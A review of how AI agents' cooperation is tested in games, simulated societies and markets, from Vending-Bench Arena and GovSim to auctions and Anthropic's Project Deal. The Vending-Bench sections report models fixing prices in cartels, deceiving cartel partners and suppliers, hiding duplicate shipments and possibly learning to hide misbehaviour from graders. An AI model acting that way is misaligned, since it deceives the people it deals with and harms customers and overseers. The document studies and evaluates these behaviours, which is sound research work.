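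Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In a study published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that margins rose at stations that adopted it, but only if they had local competitors. Where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Software that merely predicted demand better should have helped stations without competitors as well, so the pattern suggests that it weakened competition. The economists had no record of when each station adopted the software and inferred it from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour, which makes the estimates less certain. They also couldn't tell from margins alone how the programs raised them, and these programs were much simpler than today's AI agents. A testbed can still use the same kind of comparison by having the same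 agent run a shop with no rivals, with one ordinary rival and with a rival that uses the same model, and checking when its margins rise.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Agents in a pricing game do little except set prices. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, by contrast, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a simulated year. It searches for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, stocks the machine and deals with customers who demand refunds. Some of the suppliers try to cheat it. Its only score is its bank balance at the end. Vending-Bench Arena adds competition by putting several models' machines in the same location. The models may trade and collaborate, but each has its own score. In the Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the instructions also included a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to a web summary of the test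 headed *Andon Labs*. Results from such a test show how models behave under heavy pressure to make money, and may overstate how often they would misbehave under less pressure.

Futurism reported that in an early run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went to extreme lengths to beat its rivals and formed a cartel to fix prices. In a later run, which Reece (2026) recounts from a TechCrunch article, all three models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. A tester who recorded only whether a cartel held would find none in that run, and one who recorded only whether agents kept their promises would count it as a failure of cooperation. Sol had tried to fix prices and then deceived its partners, and its customers paid only one cent less than the agreed minimum.

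A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour. The company removed that training for Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, the new model no longer showed the same misbehaviour, but it was less successful in business because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals.

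Opus 4.8 still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which came out on the same day as the system card. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation therefore goes a little too far in concluding from this episode, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, that the lies and cartels disappeared with the training. Opus 4.6 had also formed a cartel before Opus 4.7 existed, so the training probably made matters worse but may not have been the only cause.

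The behaviour then returned. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only one of three competing models to initiate price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. Its successor in the Arena, Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit, in which another AI model probes it in a wide range of scenarios. Both findings can be true, because a model may behave well across a thousand varied scenarios and still fix prices when it competes for profit over a simulated year. An average over many kinds of situation is therefore a poor guide to behaviour in any one of them.

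Opus 5.5 and two rivals, GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, played four Arena games in the test that Andon Labs published in September 2026, and none of them colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time. This is better evidence of a changed propensity than the absence of cartels alone, because it shows that the model had noticed the opportunities. But all three models deceived suppliers, which a test that looked only for cartels would have missed. In a solo run, Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about 21% lower than those it had really paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had not charged it for, and Grok 4.7 wrote into its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

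The money score does not measure any of this, so an agent's profit is not evidence of good conduct or of dishonesty. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games and deceived suppliers, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest average in solo runs, $15,515, and, according to Andon Labs, never lied.

It is uncertain how well these results predict behavior in real businesses. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that they do not prove Opus 5 would act the same way in a live system. Evaluation awareness is one reason for doubt, because a model that thinks the vending machine is a game may treat a cartel as a permitted move.

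### When cooperative skill harms outsiders

Dafoe and colleagues anticipated this problem when they set out their research programme. They warned that cooperation can harm the people it excludes and undermine useful competition, and that progress in cooperative capabilities may also improve the ability to coerce. An agent that understands what others want can use that knowledge to manipulate them, and one that can commit to keeping a promise can also commit to carrying out a threat.

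In one simulation by Huang and colleagues, agents competed for a limited supply of cheap computing time, and two of them could end up tacitly moving each other forward in the queue while the rest waited. This is successful cooperation if a tester looks only at those two agents. In a subtler case, Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on its supplies, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Each delivery might well have left both sides better off than no deal. A tester would have to follow the competitor for longer to see that it was losing its ability to refuse.

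A tester could respond by scoring outsiders' welfare, and credit agents for raising their joint gain only if people outside the agreement were not harmed. This would catch both the queue and the price of 18. But it needs a rule about which losses matter, because ordinary competition also harms outsiders. The sale of the last bicycle disappoints a third person who wanted it, and a shop that cuts its price to 11 takes customers from other shops, but neither is collusion. X is therefore more useful when the tester calculates it separately for buyers, rivals and bystanders, and compares it with a baseline of fair competition instead of a world without trade.

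Even when a test scores outsiders' welfare, an agent that harms nobody in it may still be able to harm people elsewhere. The history of Opus 4.7 and 4.8 suggests that developers cannot yet easily train useful cooperative skills without harmful ones. Anderson writes that people want agents to avoid needless conflict without being exploitable and to coordinate well without secretly colluding. According to Anderson, the Arena is almost the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, so there is little published evidence on whether any model strikes that balance.

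### A minimum set of measures

Five measures apply in any domain, although what the tester records for each will differ. The table gives examples for a market and for a road where several automated cars have to merge.

| | Market | Merging traffic |
|---|---|---|
| **Each party's gain over having no agreement** | Money and goods, valued by each principal | Time each car saves |
| **Total gain as a share of the maximum** | Surplus from all trades against the best possible set of trades | Time saved against the best possible merging order |
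| **Agreement where it helps, and where it does not** | Good deals reached, bad deals refused | Safe gaps taken, unsafe gaps refused |
| **Breaches per opportunity** | Lies about rival quotes, broken promises | Failures to give way |
| **Effects on each group of outsiders, against a baseline** | Buyers' losses compared with competitive prices | Delays and near misses for cyclists and other drivers |

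The tester can calculate inequality from the first row without collecting more data. The designer should fix the definitions and the baseline before the first run and report the rows separately, because a weighted total would let a large gain for the agents' principals hide a loss to somebody else. The tester should also keep all messages and prices, in case a later reader suspects a form of collusion that nobody had thought to measure. Developers should be wary of using these measures as training rewards. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, adding a grader to detect it may teach models to hide it.

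## Starting with games and simulated societies

Games and simulated societies are the natural place to start testing how agents cooperate, because runs are cheap and can do almost no harm. Testers can also save a run, change one sentence in a copy, and continue the copy from the same point, which they can't do with a real market or motorway.

### Cooperating with strangers

Agents that have trained together may cooperate only because they are used to one another. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, was an early attempt to rule this out. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 scenarios, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 250. The agents learned by trial and error and did not use language, so Melting Pot is useful today mostly for its method.

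The designer first builds an environment with a map, objects and rules. Developers may train the agents under test, called focal agents, in this environment for as long as they like. The designer then adds background agents, whose behaviour is fixed and whom the focal agents have never met. When the focal agents are in the majority ("resident mode"), the test shows whether they keep cooperating with a few outsiders present. When they are in the minority ("visitor mode"), it shows whether they can learn the background agents' conventions. The main score is the focal agents' average reward. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also recording the background agents' rewards, because a loss there may indicate how the focal agents would affect people.

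In one scenario, sixteen players share a field of 348 berry plants, with equal numbers of red, green and blue. Players eat ripe berries and can replant unripe ones in another colour. A berry is worth 2 points to a player who prefers its colour and 1 point to anyone else. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability

p = 0.000005 × b,

where b is the number of plants of its colour. An evenly mixed field of unripe plants therefore produces about 0.2 ripe berries per step, and a field of one colour about 0.6. Everyone gains from settling on a single colour, but the players disagree about which, and each would rather eat while the others plant. In visitor mode, four focal players who prefer red join twelve background players who plant green. To a player who prefers red, the mixed field offers berries worth 0.27 points per step and an all-green field 0.61, so the visitors do better if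 they give up on red.

Even a clear score can be misleading. Agapiou and colleagues rescaled rewards so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. In a game called Coins, an agent that moved at random did so badly that all the trained agents looked good, although none had learned to cooperate. For example, if the random agent's reward is −200 and the best agent's is 10, an agent with a reward of 0 scores 0.95. In a cooking game, the random agent beat every trained agent because it stayed out of the way of the competent background cooks.

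Contestants can also win without cooperating. Twenty-three teams entered a Melting Pot contest with 51 held-back scenarios, and the winner submitted hand-written rules tailored to particular environments. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated each entry's cooperative abilities separately from its score. The leading entries were more likely to score well where no cooperation was needed, and some lower-scoring entries were better at cooperating. Testing with unfamiliar partners did not prevent this, because the teams still knew the environments.

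### The Concordia contest

Concordia applies the same method to agents that use ordinary language. A language model acts as game master, reading what each agent tries to do, deciding what happens and describing the result to the players. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (NeurIPS 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that attracted 197 participants, with 25 teams submitting final agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. Teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and prompts, so no team could win by paying for a better model.

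The contest had five environments: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance, and a reality show made up of small dilemmas. Teams practised on public versions, and the organisers then tested their agents in 14 new scenarios with different settings and partners.

In one haggling scenario, an agent playing a merchant was selling bruised apples. It said it had paid two coins for each, offered them at one and a half, and then came down to one and a quarter. A language model that summarised the conversation praised the merchant's flexibility and "cooperative intent". Selling damaged fruit at a loss may be sensible, but a real principal might ask why the agent lost three quarters of a coin per apple, and a pleasant conversation doesn't show whether the loss was justified.

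The average agent scored 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible result) to 1 (the best), and only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline agent. The organisers had labelled each scenario in advance with the skills it required. Persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points when a scenario required them. Agents lost sight of their task, made selfish choices, or said one thing and did another.

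Much of this may be due to the model, which was small even in 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the best agents of late 2026. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their agents to those scenarios. The evidence that rankings depend on partners is more lasting. When the five leading agents and the baseline played one another, the agent that had ranked first by Elo (a rating system borrowed from chess) dropped to last, and the one that had ranked fourth won. One team had built its agent to recognise copies of itself and cooperate with them. In resident mode, where most of the other players are copies, this could raise an agent's score without making it any better with strangers.

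### Changing the rules instead of the agents

The Concordia contest compared agents under the same rules. In CoopEval, a benchmark presented at the ICML conference in 2026, Tewolde and colleagues kept the agents the same and changed the rules. They used four social dilemmas:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player nothing.
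- **Public goods game:** each of three players can keep a point or pay it into a pot, which grows by half and is then shared equally. A contributor gets back only half of each point it pays in.
- **Traveller's Dilemma:** two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5, and the cheaper one earns a bonus at the other's expense. Each has a reason to undercut the other until both charge $2.
- **Trust game:** an investor decides whether to hand over another $4 to a partner who will quadruple it but may keep everything.

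The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-30B, the older GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. In a single round with no extra rules, all but GPT-4o defected almost every time, and usually every time. GPT-4o cooperated in about half its decisions, except in the public goods game, where it kept its point about 80% of the time. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so defecting was what the instructions called for. These results don't show that the models would be selfish if a principal asked for something else.

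The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | What changes | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| **Repetition** | The same players meet again and remember three rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
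| **Reputation** | Partners change, but each can see the other's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| **Extended reputation** | The record also covers earlier partners' histories | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| **Mediation** | Players can let a third party choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| **Contracts** | Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts work by making cooperation the better choice for each player. If the players of this Prisoner's Dilemma agree that a lone defector gives the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. A mediator can achieve much the same by promising to cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and to defect for anyone who delegates alone. The models proposed the contracts and mediators themselves and voted on which to use.

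In theory, all four kinds of mechanism can sustain full cooperation among selfish players. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that they differ in practice because some are easier to understand. A contract states the new incentives, whereas an agent has to interpret a partner's record. The models interpreted these records badly, cooperating less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Tewolde warns that other versions of the mechanisms might rank differently.

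The average for contracts also combines unequal scores. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while GPT-4o scored 0.45. Full cooperation produces the largest possible total in these games, so Gemini's excess came from its partners. The games also have no outsiders, so they cannot show whether the same contracts would help agents collude.

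### Sharing a lake

Many real dilemmas last longer and let the parties talk. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of this kind. In its best-known version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends for good. A run lasts at most twelve months.

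The five agents can take 50 tons a month forever, which is 10 tons each. Suppose one agent takes 20 in the first month. The lake drops to 40 tons and recovers to 80. If everyone then goes back to 10 tons, the stock recovers only to 60 and then to 20, and in the fourth month the agents empty the lake. They could have repaired the damage by taking 6 tons each in the second month, which would have left 50 tons to double to 100. Agents that behave well on average can therefore still empty the lake if they don't notice the problem and agree on who cuts back.

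Piatti and colleagues ran fifteen models available in 2024 in the fishery and in two versions with the same arithmetic, about grazing sheep and polluting a river. Most models never kept the resource from collapsing for the full year. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53% of runs. Letting agents talk reduced overuse by 21%. When a selfish newcomer joined four established agents, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33%, from eight runs in fifteen to five. That drop could be chance, but the catches also became much less equal.

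Survival improved when the researchers prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Piatti and colleagues treat this as a form of moral reasoning. But the prompt wording in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also gives agents the largest catch the lake can sustain. Some of the improvement may therefore come from agents not having to calculate this limit. A control prompt that gave only the limit would help to separate the two effects.

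A newer version lets the agents govern themselves. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, propose laws as short programs and vote on them. Each agent needed 7 tons of fish a month to survive. When there were enough fish for everyone, communities with laws lasted all twelve rounds without starvation in 75% of runs, compared with 52.5% for communities without them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for making six comparisons.

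Laws made almost no difference when the lake's sustainable catch shrank to 28 tons, enough for only four of the five agents. In this setting, Rehm tested letting the models reason at length and, separately, giving the community a reserve to share out. Each change raised survival from 2.5% to 27.5%. All eleven successful groups that reasoned at length had removed members, whereas ten of the eleven successful groups with a reserve kept all five. Rehm counts removal separately from starvation, so a tester who reads only the survival rate would miss this difference.

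*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim also gives all its agents the same rights, and introduces a simulation in which one agent may take everything left in the pool. That simulation would be a better starting point for a tester interested in a platform owner or a dominant supplier.

### Do more prisoner's dilemmas help?

Tilli's essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation is subtitled "Why another round of Prisoner's Dilemma is unlikely to be helpful". Besides the problems of the game's fame, its wording and evaluation awareness, Tilli argues that many of today's models' tendencies come from training them to be helpful and harmless. Agents trained for other purposes may behave quite differently. Even careful measurements of how a model cooperates would then be a poor guide to how its successors will behave.

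Some of the results above support Tilli. Tewolde and colleagues removed the games' names and gave the actions neutral labels, yet the models still did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, perhaps because they had seen so much text about it. In one of Rehm's experiments, changing one sentence raised agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5% to 91%. A designer can't tell from either figure how willing these agents are to sacrifice themselves in general.

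Tewolde replies that when the models and the game stay fixed and only the mechanism changes, any difference in behaviour must come from the mechanism. Rehm used the same approach to study why groups rejected laws that might have saved them. Agents voted repeatedly on one law that removed a member. It passed 8% of the time when the ballot named the member who would be removed immediately, and 55% of the time when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. In a live society, the author of the law, the state of the lake and the preceding argument would all have varied too.

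Simple games can also show where agents are weak. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested fifteen models from 2025 and earlier on games played from images. The best model at recognising what was on the screen got 85% right, but the best at predicting other players' next moves was right only 47% of the time. If such agents collided in a driving test, a designer would have reason to check how they predict others' moves before checking their image recognition.

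Tilli is right that cooperation in a game is not evidence of safety in deployment, but a controlled comparison can still show what causes agents to cooperate. Researchers need to repeat the comparison with several wordings and several models, because a cause that operates under only one wording or in only one model is not much use to a designer.

### What to require before a costlier test

A bad result in a game is a reason not to trust agents with real money, though a good result doesn't show that they are safe. Before agents trade volunteers' belongings under contracts, for example, they should show that they understand the task, such as by refusing deals that would leave the volunteers they represent worse off. If they can't do this in a simulation, a failure in the real trial will have too many possible explanations.

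The contracts should then improve results over an otherwise identical game without them. The improvement should persist with unfamiliar partners, in both resident and visitor mode, when the wording changes, and when one participant is selfish. The agents should also beat a random agent and a few hand-written rules. The tester should add outsiders to the game and check that the gains are not taken from the outsiders, weaker agents or members the group has pushed out.

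The number of runs should depend on what failure rate would be acceptable in the next test. If agents fail in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in 59 independent runs is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A tester who wants to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 5% therefore needs 59 runs without a failure. That many runs is affordable in a game. One App Store test took ten days and $1,000, so 59 like it would cost $59,000 and take more than a year and a half if run one at a time.

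Game runs are evidence only of how the agents behave under the game's conditions, so the first real trial should still be small. If the agents pass under one wording and fail under another, the tester should keep testing in simulation and find out why.

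## Testing in markets

Markets are convenient for testing cooperation because many of the gains are in money. A tester can count those gains, compare them with the best result that economic theory allows, and limit the agents' spending with a prepaid budget. Agents have also begun to trade outside the laboratory. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) cites Walmart's automated negotiations with suppliers and a 2025 survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI to help manage their money in the past year. Google worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a protocol for payments by agents (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025).

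### A simulated marketplace

Magentic Marketplace is Microsoft's open-source simulation of a market in which assistant agents act for customers and service agents act for businesses. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The customer's agent doesn't know which restaurants qualify or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents don't know the customer's budget, so the agents have to message each other to find out. Agents can search a catalogue, send and receive messages, propose orders and pay. All of these actions pass through a central server, where a tester can record them. The customers and businesses are invented, so the tester knows what each customer wants and can work out how good the agent's choice was.

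Bansal and colleagues found that the leading models of 2025 came close to the best possible result for customers, but only when the search was ideal. Performance fell sharply as the scale increased. Every model also favoured the first proposal it received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. If this means that the first of two equally good offers is 10 times as likely to win as the second, the faster business gets 91% of the orders. At 30 times, it gets 97%. A restaurant in such a market would gain more from a faster agent than from better food. A tester who counted only completed orders would miss this problem.

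The simulation makes it easy to look for the cause of the bias. A tester could have the server hold all offers for a minute and then show them together in random order. If agents then choose well, the problem was that they had been accepting offers before the alternatives arrived. If they still pick whichever offer is at the top, the bias comes from how they read a list, and making them wait won't help.

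Bansal and colleagues also tested whether businesses could manipulate the customers' agents, and found vulnerabilities across models. Trying the same tricks on real shoppers would cheat them. But the invented customers have clear, fixed preferences, while a real customer may not realize they want a quiet restaurant until they arrive at a noisy one.

### Double auctions

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade happens when a buyer's bid meets a seller's asking price. Major stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people traded under these rules, each knowing only their own limit (the most they could pay or the least they could accept). Over a few rounds, prices settled close to the competitive price, at which the number of units buyers want equals the number sellers will supply.

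Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's basic design with AI agents. They used 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with limits from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. To find the largest possible surplus, pair the buyer who can pay $3.25 with the seller who needs only $0.75, then the next buyer with the next seller, and so on:

2.50 + 2.00 + 1.50 + 1.00 + 0.50 + 0 = $7.50.

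Six trades at the competitive price of $2.00 produce this. The sixth trade adds no gain because its buyer and seller both have a limit of $2.00, so a market with only five trades can still be fully efficient.

Each experiment had five rounds of up to 300 turns. At each turn the program picked a random agent that had not yet traded in that round, and the agent could improve on the best price on its own side or accept the best one on the other side. Struski and colleagues ran ten experiments with each of three models. They measured the scatter of prices as

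α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀,

where P₀ is the competitive price and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the actual prices around it.

| | Scatter α, round 1 | Scatter α, round 5 | Share of surplus, round 1 | Share of surplus, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People (Smith, 1962)** | 11.8 | 3.5 | Not given | Not given |
| **GPT-5.4 mini** | 27.6 | 11.7 | 79% | 91% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 24.7 | 28.1 | 83% | 72% |
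| **GPT-5.4** | 20.1 | 15.6 | 47% | 67% |

Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, improved steadily, as people had, and it still ended with about three times as much scatter. The larger GPT-5.4 did worst on surplus because its agents kept improving their offers by one cent and rarely accepted a price until the gap had closed. If a bid and an asking price start a dollar apart and each turn narrows the gap by a cent, one trade takes 100 turns and a round has time for three trades. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round. In its worst round, it achieved 36% of the surplus, or $2.70 of the $7.50.

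The agents were told to maximise profit and that orders were capped, but not how large the cap was. Struski and colleagues accept that longer rounds might have produced more trades, but argue that a slow market is itself a worse one. Telling the agents how many turns remain would still be worthwhile, because an agent that cannot see a deadline may miss it for reasons largely unrelated to greed.

The paper's claim that human markets are more efficient is also less secure than its finding about prices. It gives no surplus figures for Smith's human traders and infers the difference in efficiency from how widely prices scatter. But the price of a trade does not change its total surplus, so a market can be efficient despite widely scattered prices if the right people trade with each other. The comparison with theory doesn't have this weakness, and it shows that all three models failed to capture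 some of the available surplus in every round.

These results complicate the search for price collusion. In the last round, GPT-5.4 mini's prices averaged $2.13, and nothing suggests that its sellers were colluding. A tester who took any price above $2.00 as a sign of collusion would still have accused them. Struski and colleagues recommend first checking whether a model's prices reach the competitive level when there is no collusion. If they don't, the tester should compare suspicious prices with the model's ordinary prices instead of the textbook competitive price.

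### How much traders should know

Erdogan and colleagues kept the rules, markets and models fixed and changed only what the agents knew about one another. Their auction is simpler than Smith's. Three buyers and three sellers each submit one price, which they can't revise. A program pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. Starting with the first pair, each trades at the midpoint of its two prices, until the program reaches a pair whose bid is below the asking price. With partial disclosure, agents knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost, while full disclosure gave them everyone's exact values and costs.

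They also ran a trading game in which two agents with different stocks of goods swapped some of them. Here partial disclosure meant knowing which good the other agent valued more, and full disclosure meant knowing by how much. The table gives the share of the possible surplus that the agents achieved.

| | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| **Auction: Claude Opus 5.5** | 94.6% | 64.1% |
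| **Auction: Grok 4.7** | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| **Auction: GPT-5.1** | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| **Auction: Claude Sonnet 5** | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| **Trading game: GPT-6 Sol** | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| **Trading game: GPT-5.1** | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| **Trading game: GPT-6 Luna** | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| **Trading game: Claude Sonnet 5** | 72.1% | 85.6% |

Traders who know each other's limits can fail to make a trade that would benefit both. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100 and a seller's cost is 60. If neither knows the other's limit, the buyer might bid 85 and the seller ask 75, and they trade at 80. If both know the limits, the buyer may bid 65, expecting the seller to accept anything above 60, while the seller asks 95, expecting the buyer to accept anything below 100. They don't trade, and they lose a surplus of 40. Something like this happened in the auctions. With full disclosure, sellers running on all ten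 models asked for more above their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten bid further below their values. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, the pairs that the program formed could still have produced over 99% of the possible surplus, so the agents lost surplus by bidding too low or asking too much to complete good trades.

Results in the trading game were more mixed because agents can use exact values both to find better swaps and to work out how much they can take. In one conversation, two Sonnet 5 agents that knew only each other's rankings swapped two units for two and reached the largest possible surplus. When they knew the exact values, one of them got two units for one, which increased its own gain but reduced the total surplus to 75% of the maximum. Across all the markets, Sonnet 5 still did better with full disclosure because it found better swaps more often. With ten goods to swap instead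 of two, full disclosure raised the surplus for nine of the ten models and hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's result.

Erdogan and colleagues also had agents haggle over one item, and found that agents could reach more deals but divide the gain less equally. With six messages and full disclosure, Grok 4.7 agents always reached a deal, up from 80% of the time with partial disclosure. But the seller took 98.7% of the gain when it made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. Testers therefore have to swap which agent makes the first offer, as well as which one buys and which one sells, or an advantage from going first may look like skill.

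In the auctions at least, full disclosure also did harm when agents faced different models rather than copies of themselves. All six pairings of four models did worse with it, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. However, these games have known, fixed values, and the confidence intervals cover differences between markets but not between repeated answers from the same model. The results at least suggest that testers have to treat what agents know about each other as part of the test's design. One promising arrangement gives the exact values to a mediator, which proposes a deal that either side may refuse. In the trading game, this came close to the maximum surplus without the two agents seeing each other's values.

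### Project Deal

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), its model Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions, and each agent had $100 to spend. The agents posted items, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel, and the volunteers could not step in once trading had begun. Afterwards the volunteers met to hand over the goods, and Anthropic gave each a gift card for $100 plus what their agent had earned, minus what it had spent.

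Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel, using the same interviews. In two runs, every volunteer's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each volunteer had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People exchanged the goods from only one run, in which every agent was Opus. They learned which run this was, and how the runs differed, only after answering a survey about all four.

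This is a clever way to get more evidence from a closed trial. The volunteers knew during the interviews that they would have to honour the deals in the real run, so they had a reason to describe their wishes honestly. Those wishes were then reused in three more markets where nobody could lose anything. However, the mixed markets were not real, so no volunteer experienced the consequences of having a weaker agent.

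In the real run, the agents made 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of just over $4,000. Deals averaged about $22, and each volunteer averaged between five and six purchases or sales. The agents had no fixed bargaining procedure and negotiated everything in ordinary language. One talked like a down-on-his-luck cowboy throughout, as its principal had asked.

In the two mixed runs, volunteers with Opus completed about two more deals than those with Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, the same seller sold the same broken folding bicycle to the same buyer for $38 when represented by Haiku and $65 when represented by Opus.

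The price comparison is stronger evidence than the number of deals, because some of the Opus users' extra deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users. If one volunteer's agent buys the only snowboard, for example, no one else can buy it. If everyone had switched to Opus, they would not necessarily each have made two more deals.

Instructions made much less difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After Anthropic controlled for asking prices, aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on sale prices or on the chance of a sale. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either.

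The volunteers did not seem to notice when they had a weaker agent. They rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with averages of 4.05 for deals by Opus and 4.06 for deals by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Anthropic warns that people with worse agents in real markets might not realise they are losing out.

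That is plausible, but the survey only weakly supports it. If people had no preference between the models, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur about a third of the time, so 28 people are too few to tell indifference from a moderate preference for Opus. An average of 4 can also come from equal numbers of deals rated 1 and 7. A volunteer who ranks two sets of purchases may also reasonably care more about getting a book they wanted than about $2.50.

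The trial also doesn't show how much of the possible surplus the agents achieved, because the $4,000 is only the amount that changed hands. For example, one volunteer's agent bought him the exact snowboard he already owned, which matched his taste but was probably worth very little to him.

The choice of volunteers also limits the results. They were Anthropic employees who chose to take part, knew a lot about AI and had to work with one another afterwards. One asked his agent not to haggle because "it's important to be thought of as nice". Anthropic supplied the money, and says it did not make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Every agent also ran on an Anthropic model. The results therefore show that agents can trade usefully among friendly people, and that a stronger model can get better prices even in that setting, but they provide little evidence of how the same agents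 would cope with a professional dealer or a thief.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's second market, described in *Project Swap* (2026), dealt with the problem that the snowboard illustrates. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade on their behalf on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books by interest so that the researchers could check the agents against those rankings.

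After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs of books. Ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, while guessing would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it is still a poor basis for trading, because agents that bargain well can produce a bad market if they misjudge what their principals want. Suppose two agents agree on a swap that each believes its principal would like, and each is right 61% of the time, independently of the other. The swap then benefits both people in only 37% of cases (0.61 × 0.61) and leaves both worse off in 15%. The real figures were probably better, because it is easier to tell a favourite from a book someone would hate than to separate two middling ones.

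That is roughly what Anthropic found. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the people they represented. In Project Deal, a tester could not easily have told whether a disappointing purchase came from a bad interview or from bad bargaining. With the rankings, a tester can check the agent's understanding of the person it represents before trading starts.

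Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. An agent's model again affected its negotiation results more than its instructions did. This is better evidence than Project Deal's four runs, because repeating whole markets shows how much results vary by chance. It still covers only one company's employees and its own models, with stakes no higher than a second-hand book. The result applies only to the instructions Anthropic tried. Telling an agent to ask its principal three more questions, for example, might help more than any change in bargaining style.

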